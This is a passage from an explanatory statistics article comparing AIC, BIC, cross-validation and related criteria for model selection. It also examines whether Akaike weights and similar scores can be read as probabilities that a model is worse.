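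The lasso caused much more disagreement in *What is in the model?*, where Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025) simulated regressions with three real and three useless predictors. They generated 100 data sets in each setting, with samples of 50 to 6,400 observations. As the sample grew, the share of data sets in which AIC selected exactly the three real predictors levelled off at about 69%, whether it compared all 64 models or only those the lasso proposed. When ten-fold cross-validation set the strength of the lasso penalty, that share never exceeded 23%. The two approaches must therefore have chosen different predictors in almost half of the large samples.

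This doesn't contradict Stone, because the lasso shrinks its coefficients and so is not fitted by maximum likelihood. A strong penalty would remove the useless predictors but also shrink the coefficients of the useful ones too much, which harms prediction. Cross-validation therefore selects a weak penalty. Some useless predictors stay in the model, so the selected set is wrong, but their coefficients are small and do little harm to the predictions.

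In *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a case that violates more of Stone's conditions. They simulated answers to questionnaires that measured three underlying traits and used several criteria to estimate the number of traits. AIC did reasonably well, while five-fold cross-validation tended to find too many. The one-standard-error rule reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

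In these models every person has a separate score on every trait, so 200 people and three traits require 600 scores, and the number of parameters grows with the sample. Zhou and colleagues also used Bayesian estimates instead of maximum likelihood. AIC's penalty is for predicting new answers from the same people, whose trait scores the model has already estimated, but their cross-validation tested predictions for people whose answers were not used to fit the model. There was therefore little reason to expect the two methods to agree, even in a large sample.

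## Predicting well versus finding the true model

AIC has a 16% chance of keeping a useless parameter, and more data does not reduce it. This is a serious fault if the aim is to find out whether the parameter matters, but it does little harm to forecasts, because with plenty of data the parameter's estimate is close to zero. No method fully achieves both aims.

### Consistent and efficient selection

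A selection method is consistent if the probability that it chooses the smallest true model tends to 1 as the sample grows. A model is true if some values of its parameters exactly reproduce the process that generated the data. The definition specifies the smallest because any larger model that contains a true one is also true.

Efficiency is about predictions. Define a fitted model's excess loss as its expected loss on new data minus the loss that the true process itself would incur. With the log score, this is the information loss. A method is efficient if the ratio

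lowest excess loss among the candidates / excess loss of the chosen model

tends to 1 in probability as the sample grows. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, show how much depends on subtracting the unavoidable loss. Their example uses autoregressions, which predict each value of a series from the values just before it. The order of an autoregression is how many earlier values it uses. If the true order is 2, a model of order 3 has total prediction error that becomes indistinguishable from the true model's. But its excess loss stays half as large again, because it estimates three coefficients instead of two, so its ratio tends to 2/3.

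Efficiency is meaningful even if no candidate model is true, but consistency is not. If the candidates include a true model of fixed size, a consistent criterion is normally also efficient. In that case, AIC is neither consistent nor efficient if the candidates also include a larger true model.

### BIC

The best-known consistent method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

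BIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + *K* log *n*

As with AIC, a lower BIC is better. Each parameter adds log *n* to BIC, where *n* is the number of observations, compared with 2 for AIC. BIC's penalty is larger when there are eight or more observations, and with 1,000 observations it is 6.9 per parameter.

BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison, which scores each model by its likelihood averaged over a prior distribution for its parameters. In a large sample, only parameter values within about 1/√*n* of the best fit have an appreciable likelihood. With *K* parameters, those values take up a share of the prior proportional to *n* to the power −*K*/2. The average likelihood is therefore roughly the maximised likelihood times that share, and −2 times the logarithm of this product is BIC plus a constant.

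BIC drops the constant, which contains the prior's entire contribution. Suppose 100 observations are normal with variance 1, and we compare a model whose mean is fixed at zero with one whose mean has a normal prior centered on zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the exact Bayesian penalty for the extra parameter is 4.62, and BIC's is 4.61. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the exact penalty is 9.21, because most of the prior then lies on values that fit badly. BIC therefore matches some priors much better than others, although in a large enough sample the data outweigh the difference.

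### One useless parameter

BIC keeps an extra parameter when twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds log *n*, rather than 2, the threshold for AIC. The same chi-square calculation that gives AIC a 0.157 probability of keeping a useless parameter gives BIC a probability of 0.032 with 100 observations and 0.009 with 1,000. BIC's probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as *n* grows.

Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, simulated data from a cubic and let both criteria choose among polynomials of degree one to five, so two of the terms on offer were useless. In 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the cubic won this often:

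| Observations | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 47% | 52% |
| 50 | 76% | 93% |
| 250 | 77% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 99% |

AIC's chance of choosing the true model approaches 79% as the sample grows, according to the chi-square calculation for two useless terms added one at a time. More data would therefore hardly have improved its result.

Leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC here because, by Stone's argument, their scores converge. Adding more held-out cases does not eventually make it detect the useless parameter reliably. The parameter's estimate shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate, so the harm it does to each prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The total harm over *n* predictions therefore stays the same size, and so does the noise in the comparison.

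### Many small effects

BIC's stricter penalty can hurt prediction when the truth is more complex than any candidate model and the effects of successive terms shrink gradually. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, shows that, in large samples, the smaller of two nested models is at least as precise if the extra parameter's true value is within one standard error of the value the smaller model assigns it. A significance test at the 5% level would detect an effect exactly at that limit only 17% of the time. A term can therefore be worth including even when a test would probably not detect its effect.

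AIC's penalty suits this borderline, a true effect of one standard error. Let *z* be an estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. If the true effect is δ standard errors, *z*² averages δ² + 1, which exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 exactly when δ exceeds 1. With 1,000 observations, BIC's threshold is 6.9, and the average *z*² exceeds it only when δ is more than 2.4.

Suppose the outcome depends on infinitely many uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, whose coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The error variance is 1, and the models add the predictors in that order. Leaving out the predictor with coefficient 1/*j* adds 1/*j*² to the squared error, and estimating its coefficient from *n* observations adds about 1/*n*. With 1,000 observations, the model with 31 predictors predicts best. AIC's average score is also lowest at 31, but BIC's is lowest at 13, where the excess squared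 error is about 39% higher. With a million observations, the best number is 1,000, but BIC's average score is lowest at 279, where the excess error is 93% higher. BIC does relatively worse here with more data because its penalty per predictor grows with the number of observations.

Ding and colleagues compared how well the criteria chose among autoregressions of order 1 to 15 on simulated series of 500 values. In one setting, each value was a new random shock minus 0.8 times the previous shock. Written as an autoregression, this process has infinite order, with coefficients of size 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The table shows averages over 100 simulations per setting. Efficiency is the ratio defined earlier, so 1 is perfect.

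| True process | AIC: average order | AIC: efficiency | BIC: average order | BIC: efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 3 | 4.0 | 0.78 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| Order 10 | 7.0 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Infinite order | 9.3 | 0.77 | 5.4 | 0.56 |

In theory AIC's efficiency tends to 1 in the last row, but 500 values are too few to get close to that. In the middle row, BIC did worse even though the true model was on the list, because 500 values were too few to estimate ten coefficients well and the best model for prediction was smaller than the true one.

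*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which the larger model predicts a fresh copy of the data better, but its advantage in likelihood stays bounded as the sample grows. Any criterion whose penalty per parameter grows without limit, such as BIC, therefore selects the worse predictor with probability tending to 1.

### Cross-validation with most of the data held out

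Cross-validation can be made consistent by holding out most of the data. Suppose we fit two models to *a* observations and validate them on *b* others, and the larger model has one useless coefficient. Its estimate will be off by about σ/√*a*, which raises the expected squared error of each prediction by about σ²/*a*. The noise in the difference between the models' average errors is about 2σ²/√(*ab*). Dividing the first by the second gives

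signal / noise = ½ √(*b*/*a*)

so the useless coefficient is sure to be exposed only if the validation part grows much faster than the fitting part. The fitting part must grow too, or small real effects would never show up. With ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, *b*/*a* stays fixed, and so does the chance of a mistake.

This leads to what Ding and colleagues call the cross-validation paradox. They simulated a regression with two real predictors and a useless third, and used 100 random splits of each data set to decide whether to include the third. They started with 20 observations for fitting and 80 for validation, then repeatedly added 50 to each set. The last column is the rate implied by the fold-size penalty described earlier.

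| Observations | Used for fitting | Correct choice, simulated | Correct choice, from the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 70 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 300 | 120 | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 400 | 170 | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| 500 | 220 | 92.5% | 93.0% |

With five times as much data, the choice between the two models got worse because the share of the data left for validation fell from 80% to 56%. Both models were estimated more accurately, which made them harder to tell apart.

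Setting Shao's penalty equal to log *n* gives the split at which cross-validation matches BIC:

number left out = *n* × (1 − 1/(log *n* − 1))

This is about 72 cases out of 100, 831 out of 1,000 and 8,782 out of 10,000.

However, cross-validation then compares the models as they would perform with far less data than the forecaster has. Like BIC, it handles small effects poorly, and if the fitting part is very small it can choose a much worse model. Ding and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among six small neural networks for recognising handwritten digits. The chosen network correctly classified 93.0% of 35,000 further images when they held out 5% of the data, but 72.2% when they held out 95%.

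### Yang's impossibility result

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no penalty can both find the true model when there is one and predict as well as AIC, if predicting well means that the worst-case error shrinks at the best possible rate as the sample size *n* grows. The worst-case error is the highest expected squared error over all the values that the true coefficients might take. When the true model has a fixed number of coefficients, the best possible method keeps this error proportional to 1/*n*, and so does AIC.

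The theorem has these premises:

1. The candidates include two nested linear regressions with independent normal errors. The larger has an additional term, unrelated to the terms in the smaller one, whose average square over the observed inputs settles neither at zero nor at infinity.
2. Some regression function in the smaller model belongs to no candidate except those that contain the smaller model. This rules out a rival that could also count as the right answer.
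3. The method is consistent.
4. We measure error at the observed inputs, and the worst case may be a different one at each sample size.

The conclusion is that *n* times the worst-case error grows without limit. The proof is easiest to follow when the smaller model has no parameters and the larger has a single slope, which is either zero or positive:

1. If the slope is zero, a consistent method must keep it with a probability that tends to zero.
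2. Among all methods with a given probability of keeping a zero slope, the one that misses real slopes least often keeps the slope whenever *z* exceeds some threshold *t*. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for thresholds.
3. For the first probability to tend to zero, *t* must tend to infinity.
4. Now let the true slope be *t*/2 standard errors. The estimate will usually land near *t*/2, well short of the threshold, so the method drops the slope with probability tending to 1.
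5. Dropping it costs *t*²/4, in units where estimating it costs 1. As *t* grows, so does this cost, without limit.

The argument doesn't depend on how the method works, so it applies to every adaptive penalty too. The table shows the size of the effect when the slope may have either sign and the error variance is known. Losses are in the same units, averaged over samples.

| Method | Keeps a useless slope | Cost if the slope is useless | Cost at the worst slope |
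| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always keep it | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| AIC, any sample size | 15.7% | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| BIC, 100 observations | 3.2% | 0.20 | 2.82 |
| BIC, 1,000 observations | 0.9% | 0.07 | 3.96 |
| BIC, 1,000,000 observations | 0.02% | 0.003 | 7.71 |

Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, object that the proof relies on an artificial sequence of slopes, which shrink as the data accumulate at just the rate that keeps them below the threshold. If the slope were always slightly larger, say 1.1*t* standard errors, the method would find it with probability tending to 1. If it were always a fixed number of standard errors, the loss in prediction would stay bounded. They call the slopes used in the proof "extreme, even pathological" and show that a method can have both properties if we exclude them.

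They are right about the sequence, but an analyst has only one sample. With 1,000 observations, BIC's worst slope is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and a real effect of that size is not pathological. A better reason not to worry is that the penalty for being consistent grows so slowly. Even at its worst slope, BIC's excess error with 1,000 observations is only 0.4% of the error variance, though the excess would add up in a model with many such slopes. Ding and colleagues likewise warn against giving the worst case too much weight, since guarding against it means keeping variables of little use.

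### Switching models as data arrive

*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) traces the slow convergence of Bayesian methods to their judging a model by its total log score since the first observation. They do this because the average likelihood, which BIC approximates, is also a product of one-step forecasts, each made from the data before it. Estimating a parameter from *i* observations lowers the log score on the next one by about 1/(2*i*). These reductions add up to about ½ log *n*, which is BIC's penalty after doubling. AIC instead estimates how well the model would predict now.

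Their example uses the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of about 40,000 bits (units of base-2 log score). After that, the larger model predicts better. But a Bayesian average of the two keeps giving most of its weight to the simpler model until the larger model's total score catches up, at about 310,000 characters.

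Van Erven and colleagues' remedy, the switch distribution, puts the prior on sequences of models instead of on single models. One sequence might use the simpler model for 100,000 characters and the larger one from then on. Bayes' rule then reweights the sequences as data arrive, so the forecasts move to the larger model almost as soon as it begins to do better. The prior also gives some probability to switching a few times and then stopping for good, which makes the method consistent. For a fixed set of models, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations.

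Van Erven and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best worst-case rate when estimating a distribution with a histogram, and in some regression problems where the truth is infinitely complex. They measure error differently from Yang, whose theorem their result seems to contradict. Yang lets the worst case change with the sample size, while they hold the truth fixed and add up the losses at every sample size up to *n*. They suspect that this explains the apparent contradiction but have not proved it, and they expect that their method would also miss Yang's rate where his theorem applies.

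The same reasoning applies to tests on ordered data. According to Ding and colleagues, summing a regression's squared one-step forecast errors from the start of a series selects models much as BIC does, while summing only the errors near the end can behave like AIC.

### The bridge criterion

Another way round the theorem is to ask for efficiency instead of the best worst-case rate. Efficiency concerns one fixed truth at a time, so the hidden slope in Yang's proof cannot keep shrinking as the sample grows. The bridge criterion, which Ding and colleagues recommend when it is unclear whether a small true model exists, is

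−2 × maximised log-likelihood + *c* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)

with a suggested *c* of *n* to the power 2/3. It considers only models no larger than the one AIC chooses. With 500 observations *c* is 63, so the fourth parameter costs 15.7, far more than under BIC, while the twentieth costs 3.1, about half of BIC's 6.2. A small true model is therefore well protected against useless additions. If the truth is infinitely complex, the evidence for more terms outruns the falling price, and the criterion ends up near AIC's choice.

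The bridge criterion is consistent and efficient when there is a small true model, and efficient when there is none. In the simulated autoregressions, its efficiency was 0.93 for order 3, 0.67 for order 10 and 0.76 for infinite order. Each time it fell between AIC and BIC, much closer to the better of the two.

We can also let the data choose between AIC and BIC. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) shows that this is efficient in both the parametric and nonparametric cases if we can tell which one we are in. Cross-validation can also choose between AIC and BIC, provided that the validation part of the data grows much faster than the fitting part. This is again efficient for each fixed truth, but Yang's theorem still applies to the worst case.

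### Is a true model ever among the candidates?

Consistency is worth having only if one of the candidate models could be true, which Burnham and Anderson deny and many others doubt. Bardet, Kare and Kengne (2021), in *Efficient and Consistent Data-Driven Model Selection for Time Series*, grant that an infinitely complex process is often the more plausible assumption. But they assume that a finite list of candidates includes the true model, and prove that consistent criteria then also predict better than AIC. Whether a candidate could be true therefore matters even to people who care only about forecasts.

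Song mentions a further objection, that anyone who has put the true model on the list must already know it. This argument is weak because six possible predictors give 64 regressions, and one of them may be right without anyone knowing which.

Van Erven and colleagues defend consistency by arguing that scientists often ask whether one thing depends on another. Some variables really are irrelevant to an outcome, and a method that keeps including them no matter how much data it has gives the wrong answer. Ding and colleagues add that a true model is an idealisation, but no worse than those behind the theory that favours AIC. Their example is medical researchers deciding which genes to study in costly experiments. AIC might select several genes whose effects are too small to confirm in a follow-up study, while BIC would mostly leave them out.

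For prediction, whether a true model exists matters less than how large the effects are relative to the noise at the present sample size. The true model was among the candidates for Ding and colleagues' process of order 10. With 500 values the process behaved as though no candidate were true, but with 2,000 the true model predicted best. Conversely, one small model can remain the best predictor over a wide range of sample sizes even when the truth is infinitely complex. BIC does well when every effect is either negligible or several standard errors from zero, and AIC does well when many effects lie in between.

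On real data, AIC and BIC may differ much more in the models they select than in how well those models predict. Guerrier and Victoria-Feser (2015), in *A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection*, predicted height for age in 1,927 Zambian children from 31 possible factors. A stepwise search selected 12 parameters with AIC and 8 with BIC. The cross-validated squared errors were 2.52 for AIC and 2.61 for BIC, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.19. When the search also covered interactions between the factors, AIC selected 32 parameters and BIC 9, with errors of 2.58 and 2.44. Either criterion would have worked for predicting the children's heights, but the two lead to very different conclusions about what those heights depend on.

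## Can a relative likelihood be read as the probability that a model is worse?

A relative likelihood is not a probability. Analysts often convert it into one, and some software prints the result, but the conversion relies on an unusual prior and ignores how uncertain the AIC difference is.

### From AIC differences to weights

The relative likelihood compares a model's AIC with the lowest AIC in the set:

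relative likelihood = exp((lowest AIC − this model's AIC)/2)

Dividing AIC by −2 gives an estimated log score on new data, so taking the exponential of a difference in log score gives a ratio of likelihoods. If two models have the same number of parameters, the relative likelihood is the ratio of their maximised likelihoods. Otherwise, each extra parameter in a model multiplies its relative likelihood by 1/*e*, or about 0.368. Dividing each relative likelihood by the sum over all the models gives the Akaike weights, which add up to 1.

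| AIC | Relative likelihood | Akaike weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.728 |
| 102 | 0.368 | 0.268 |
| 110 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Burnham and Anderson present the second model's relative likelihood of 0.368 as odds, 0.368 to 1. On their reading, if we consider only the first two models, the second is worse with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.731. A common mistake is to subtract 0.368 from 1, which gives 0.632. The error is largest when two models tie, because both relative likelihoods are then 1 and subtracting from 1 gives a probability of zero instead of one half.

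Inconsistent names make this mistake easier. Burnham and Anderson define an evidence ratio as one model's relative likelihood divided by another's, which is 2.7 for the first two models here. But the code of an R function, *akaike weights*, uses "evidence_ratio" for the 0.731.

### The argument for reading weights as probabilities

In several papers from 1978 onwards, Akaike proposed treating exp(−AIC/2) as the likelihood of a model. Burnham and Anderson see this as an extension of ordinary likelihood, which measures how well the data support each parameter value within one model. They treat the identity of the best model as another unknown, and use the relative likelihood to measure the support for each candidate.

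By their rule of thumb, a model within 2 AIC units of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 units behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 units behind has essentially none. The evidence ratio is 2.7 for a difference of 2 units, 7.4 for 4, 148 for 10 and 22,026 for 20.

An evidence ratio compares only two models, so it doesn't measure how likely either is to be the best of the whole set. Burnham and Anderson illustrate this with a raffle in which Bob holds 100 tickets and everyone else holds one. Bob's chance of winning is 100 times that of any other person, and if we know that either Bob or one particular rival won, the probability that it was Bob is 0.99. But if more than 100 other people enter, Bob will probably lose.

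Burnham and Anderson interpret a model's Akaike weight as the probability that it has the least information loss in the whole set, given that one of the models must. In their 2004 article, they concede that this reading is only "heuristic" within information theory, and they base it on a Bayesian derivation.

Wagenmakers and Farrell (2004), in *AIC model selection using Akaike weights*, brought the same reading to cognitive psychology. Their invented example has five models, with AIC values of 204, 202, 206, 206 and 214. The best model has a weight of only 0.61, so choosing it and discarding the others would create false confidence. Weights can also be added to compare groups of models. The first two models are versions of one theory and the next two of another, and their summed weights favour the first theory by about 5 to 1. Wagenmakers and Farrell add that another sample would probably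 give different weights.

The statistics program Prism uses the difference in AICc to calculate what its maker, GraphPad, calls "the probability that each model is correct". For the seven yearly values, AICc gives the curve a relative likelihood of 0.009, so by this calculation, the line has a 99% probability of being correct. AIC gives the line a relative likelihood of 0.27, so the same calculation using AIC would give the curve a 79% probability of being correct. GraphPad warns that a third, untried model might fit far better than either.

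### The prior behind the weights

Burnham and Anderson learned of the Bayesian derivation in March 2002, while they were checking the final proofs of their book. It starts from BIC, which approximates a Bayesian comparison:

probability of a model, given the data ∝ prior probability × exp(−BIC/2)

To obtain the Akaike weights, we need a prior that cancels the difference between BIC's penalty and AIC's:

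prior probability ∝ exp(*K* log(*n*)/2 − *K*) = (√*n*/*e*)^*K*

Each extra parameter therefore multiplies a model's prior probability by √*n*/*e*, which is 3.7 with 100 observations, 11.6 with 1,000 and 368 with a million. Before seeing any data, the analyst must believe that larger models are more probable, and believe it more strongly if the sample will be larger.

Burnham and Anderson defend this. They take the prior to be about which model will be best once its parameters are estimated from *n* observations, and a larger sample can support more parameters. They argue that equal priors are not neutral either, because they imply that the target is the truth rather than the best approximation the sample allows. This explains why the prior should favour larger models as the sample grows, but not why the factor should be √*n*/*e*, which comes from working backwards from AIC.

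Link and Barker (2006), in *Model Weights and the Foundations of Multimodel Inference*, illustrate the prior's effect with a study of brown trout in New Zealand. They compared five logistic regressions to test whether a tagged fish's chance of returning to spawn the next year depended on its sex or length. The simplest model had no predictors, and the most complex had sex, length and their interaction. AIC's prior puts more than 99% of the probability on the two most complex models and gives odds of 4,621 to 1 against the simplest being the true one of the five.

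The table gives the resulting probabilities for the simplest and most complex models. A full Bayesian analysis also needs a prior for each model's coefficients, and Link and Barker tried several such priors.

| Prior on the models | Treatment of the coefficients | Simplest model | Most complex model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | BIC approximation | 0.920 | 0.000 |
| Equal | Moderate prior | 0.894 | 0.002 |
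| AIC's | BIC approximation (the Akaike weights) | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| AIC's | Moderate prior | 0.063 | 0.751 |
| AIC's | Very vague prior | 0.807 | 0.007 |

With equal priors, the simplest model is about 90% probable, but its Akaike weight is 26%. Accepting AIC's prior isn't enough to justify reading the weights as probabilities, because that reading also depends on BIC's approximation. With AIC's prior on the models, an exact calculation gives the simplest model a probability between 6% and 81%, depending on the prior for the coefficients.

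Link and Barker accept model weights, but they argue that a weighted average of forecasts follows the laws of probability only if each weight is the probability that its model is true, given that one of the set is true. They recommend that analysts choose the prior on the models openly and then use BIC or, preferably, exact calculations. Their argument allows weights chosen only because the average predicts well, but such weights need not be probabilities.

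### A useless parameter

An Akaike weight depends on the size of an AIC difference, but not on how accurately we know it. Link and Barker imagine a case where AIC measures information loss almost perfectly. The model with the lowest AIC would then certainly be the best, but its weight could still be well below 1.

A model that adds one useless parameter to a smaller model never fits the data worse, so its AIC can be at most 2 higher. Its relative likelihood therefore can't fall below 0.368. If the two models' Akaike weights are read as probabilities, the probability that the larger model is worse can't exceed 0.731. It averages 0.62, whether there are a thousand observations or a billion.

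The larger model is certain to predict worse, because the true value of the extra parameter is zero and the estimate is not. A Bayesian comparison with a fixed prior would give this a steadily higher probability as *n* grows. With AIC's prior the probability does not keep rising, because the evidence against the parameter and the prior odds in its favour both grow in proportion to √*n* and cancel.

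The limit rises with the number of useless parameters. With five, the weight read as the probability that the larger model is worse can reach 0.993, and it is at least 0.94 in half of samples.

One useless parameter lowers the log score by only half a unit on average over a new sample as large as the old one. It therefore matters little which of the two models AIC chooses, but that does not justify reading the weights as probabilities. The probability that a model is worse should approach 1 when the model is certainly worse, even if it is only slightly worse.

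### Near-copies

A model's weight also depends on which other models are in the set. Suppose we add a fourth model to the three with AIC values of 100, 102 and 110. It is a near-copy of the second, perhaps the same regression with temperature measured at a neighbouring weather station, and it also has an AIC of 102.

Including the second model twice lowers the best model's weight from 0.728 to 0.574 and raises the second model's total weight from 0.268 to 0.422. With ten copies, the best model's weight is 0.21 and the copies share 0.79. The idea behind the second model now looks more probable than the idea behind the best model, although the copies add no information about the data. The evidence ratio between any two models stays the same.

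This is a flaw in the prior, which treats every model on the list as a separate possibility. Link and Barker's argument for reading weights as probabilities requires that no two models in the set be identical. Burnham and Anderson's general formula multiplies each relative likelihood by a prior probability, and they recognise overlap between models as one reason to make these priors unequal. Splitting one model's prior among its copies restores the original weights. But with 64 regressions built from six predictors, it is much harder to say which models are copies of which.

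The same problem affects sums of weights. Wagenmakers and Farrell's two theories had two models each, so the comparison was fair in that respect. A theory with ten models would have started with an advantage over one with two.

### A large difference that is mostly luck

The opposite failure occurs when the AIC difference is large but very uncertain. Suppose two models with no fitted parameters forecast rain on 100 days. Each day, one gives rain a probability of 80% and the other 20%. Model A gives the actual outcome a probability of 80% on 52 days, and model B does so on the other 48.

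Each day that a model gives the higher probability to the outcome that occurs, its log score rises by log 4, or 1.39, relative to the other model's. Model A has done this on four more days than model B, so its log score is higher by 5.5 and its AIC is lower by 11.1. By the rule of thumb, B has essentially no support. B's relative likelihood is 1/256, and A's Akaike weight is 0.996.

But 52 out of 100 is an ordinary result for a fair coin. If the two models were equally good, one of them would be at least four days ahead 76% of the time. With 10,000 days, a lead of at least four days would occur 98% of the time, so more data would make false confidence more common.

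If one of the two models were exactly true, the Bayesian calculation would be right and the odds would be 256 to 1 for A. But a true model would have given the actual outcome the higher probability on about 80 days, not 52, so the data rule out both. The weights still divide all the probability between these two models, even though both predict worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have a total log score of −69.3, compared with −88.9 for A.

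Barker and Link (2015), in *Truth, models, model sets, AIC, and multimodel inference*, maintain that only Bayesian arguments justify treating weights as model probabilities. They accept that this means treating the model as an exact description of how the data arose, so they call for more checking of the models.

### Testing an AIC difference

A statistical test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one we observed. The usual test for nested models is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square distribution. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014) point out in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* that when the models differ by one parameter, this statistic equals the larger model's AIC advantage plus 2. We can therefore convert an AIC difference into a likelihood-ratio statistic,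 and vice versa.

| Larger model's lead in AIC | Probability that the smaller is worse, from the weights | Test statistic | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 12 | 0.0005 |

The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if the extra parameter is useless, not the probability that the parameter is useless. A result that is just significant at the 5% level gives the larger model a weight of only about 0.7, which is weaker support than many people read into a significant result.

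The p-value that corresponds to a given relative likelihood depends on how many extra parameters the larger model has. If the larger model has an AIC 2 lower than the smaller one, the smaller model's relative likelihood is always 0.368, but the p-value from a likelihood-ratio test is 0.046 with one extra parameter, 0.035 with five and 0.015 with ten. Burnham and Anderson advise against ranking models by AIC and then testing whether the best is significantly better than the second. They regard AIC and significance testing as separate approaches.

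Quang Vuong's 1989 test for models that are not nested divides the difference in total log-likelihood by its paired standard error, as in the comparison of held-out scores. For the rain models this gives 5.5/13.9, or 0.4 standard errors, which is negligible evidence for either model. The test requires the two models' best versions to make different predictions. Its normal approximation therefore fails when one model only adds a useless parameter to the other, and the difference follows a chi-square distribution instead.

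H. Linhart had proposed a test for the difference between two AIC values the year before. Burnham and Anderson cite it when they say that their rules of thumb may need larger values for non-nested models. The rain example suggests that no fixed value would be enough, because the chance variation in the difference grows with the sample. In the 1990s Hidetoshi Shimodaira extended such tests to sets of many models. The method allows for the best score being partly due to chance, and lists every model that is not significantly worse than the best.

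### How often a model wins in bootstrap samples

The bootstrap imitates drawing new samples by drawing *n* observations at random from the data, with replacement. We can measure how stable a choice of model is by drawing 10,000 such samples, fitting every model to each sample and counting how often each model has the lowest AIC. Burnham and Anderson describe this method but usually prefer Akaike weights, because they found no particular advantage in the bootstrap frequencies, which take far more computing.

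One advantage of bootstrapping is that it reflects uncertainty that the weight leaves out. In the rain example, model A has a weight of 0.996, but it would win in about 65% of bootstrap samples of the 100 days if we split the ties evenly.

The bootstrap has its own bias when models have fitted parameters. It treats the sample as the population, and in the sample a useless parameter's estimate is never exactly zero. The estimate in a bootstrap sample varies both because the original sample was random and because the draw from it was random, so its variance is twice as large as it should be.

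Janitza and colleagues demonstrated this with 500,000 simulated samples in which one predictor was useless. The likelihood-ratio statistic averaged 1.00 on the original samples, as it should, and 2.00 on bootstrap samples. A two-sided test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis in 17% of bootstrap samples. By the same reasoning, AIC keeps a useless parameter in 32% of bootstrap samples, compared with 16% of original samples. Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff had already warned of the problem in *Naïve Nonparametric Bootstrap Model Weights Are Biased* (2004).

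In 2003, Harald Steck and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a correction that raises AIC's penalty on bootstrap samples from 2 to 3 per parameter. This removes the bias in the average score but not the extra variance, so AIC would still keep a useless parameter in 22% of bootstrap samples. Another remedy is to draw smaller samples without replacement.

Even with a perfect bootstrap, a model's selection frequency would estimate the probability that AIC would choose the model again in a new sample, not the probability that the model is best. For example, AIC chooses the smaller model over one with an added useless parameter in 84% of large samples, although the smaller model is better every time.

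### Counterparts for cross-validation

Cross-validation software can report a probability that a model is worse. The loo package for R, which accompanies the Bayesian modelling software Stan, compares each model with the one that has the highest leave-one-out log score. It reports the difference, the paired standard error and p_worse. Stan's *loo glossary* describes p_worse as the probability that the model predicts worse than the best-ranked one, assuming the uncertainty in the difference is normally distributed.

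The case study *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* gives an example with four models. The last column shows what the Akaike formula would give for the same lead in log score.

| Model | Behind the best by | Standard error | p_worse | From the Akaike formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| M1 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 0.982 |
| M2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.991 |

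M2 is furthest behind the leader, but M3 is the most likely to be worse than the leader because its deficit is more consistent across observations. The Akaike formula uses only the total deficit. Each p_worse compares one model with the leader, so these probabilities do not add up to 1, and adding a near-copy of a losing model would not change the other models' values.

The software flags all three results for having fewer than 100 observations. With few observations or a badly wrong model, the true standard error can be twice the estimate, according to Quantargo's *loo glossary*, an older version of the documentation. Doubling the standard errors here would lower the three probabilities to 0.89, 0.80 and 0.83. These probabilities are also not adjusted for the possibility that the top-ranked model came first by luck.

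A user who commented on Aki's *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, the 2026 announcement of p_worse, had written the same regression in two ways and got practically identical predictions. The second version scored 0.1 lower, but its p_worse was 1.00. The reply explained that the standard error was so small that even this difference looked certain, and advised caution whenever the difference is below 4. The Akaike formula would have given about 0.52, which is more useful here for someone choosing a model, though you can't tell from either number that the choice doesn't matter.

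Pseudo-BMA weights (BMA stands for Bayesian model averaging) are Akaike weights with the leave-one-out log score in place of AIC:

weight ∝ exp(leave-one-out log score)

Pseudo-BMA weights have the same weaknesses. For the rain models, which have no parameters to fit, they equal the Akaike weights, so A gets 0.996. A variant, pseudo-BMA+, accounts for uncertainty in the scores by averaging the weights over many random reweightings of the observations. It would give A a weight of about 0.65.

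Stacking drops the idea of a best model. It chooses the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the combined forecast has the highest possible held-out log score:

maximise the sum over observations of log(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …)

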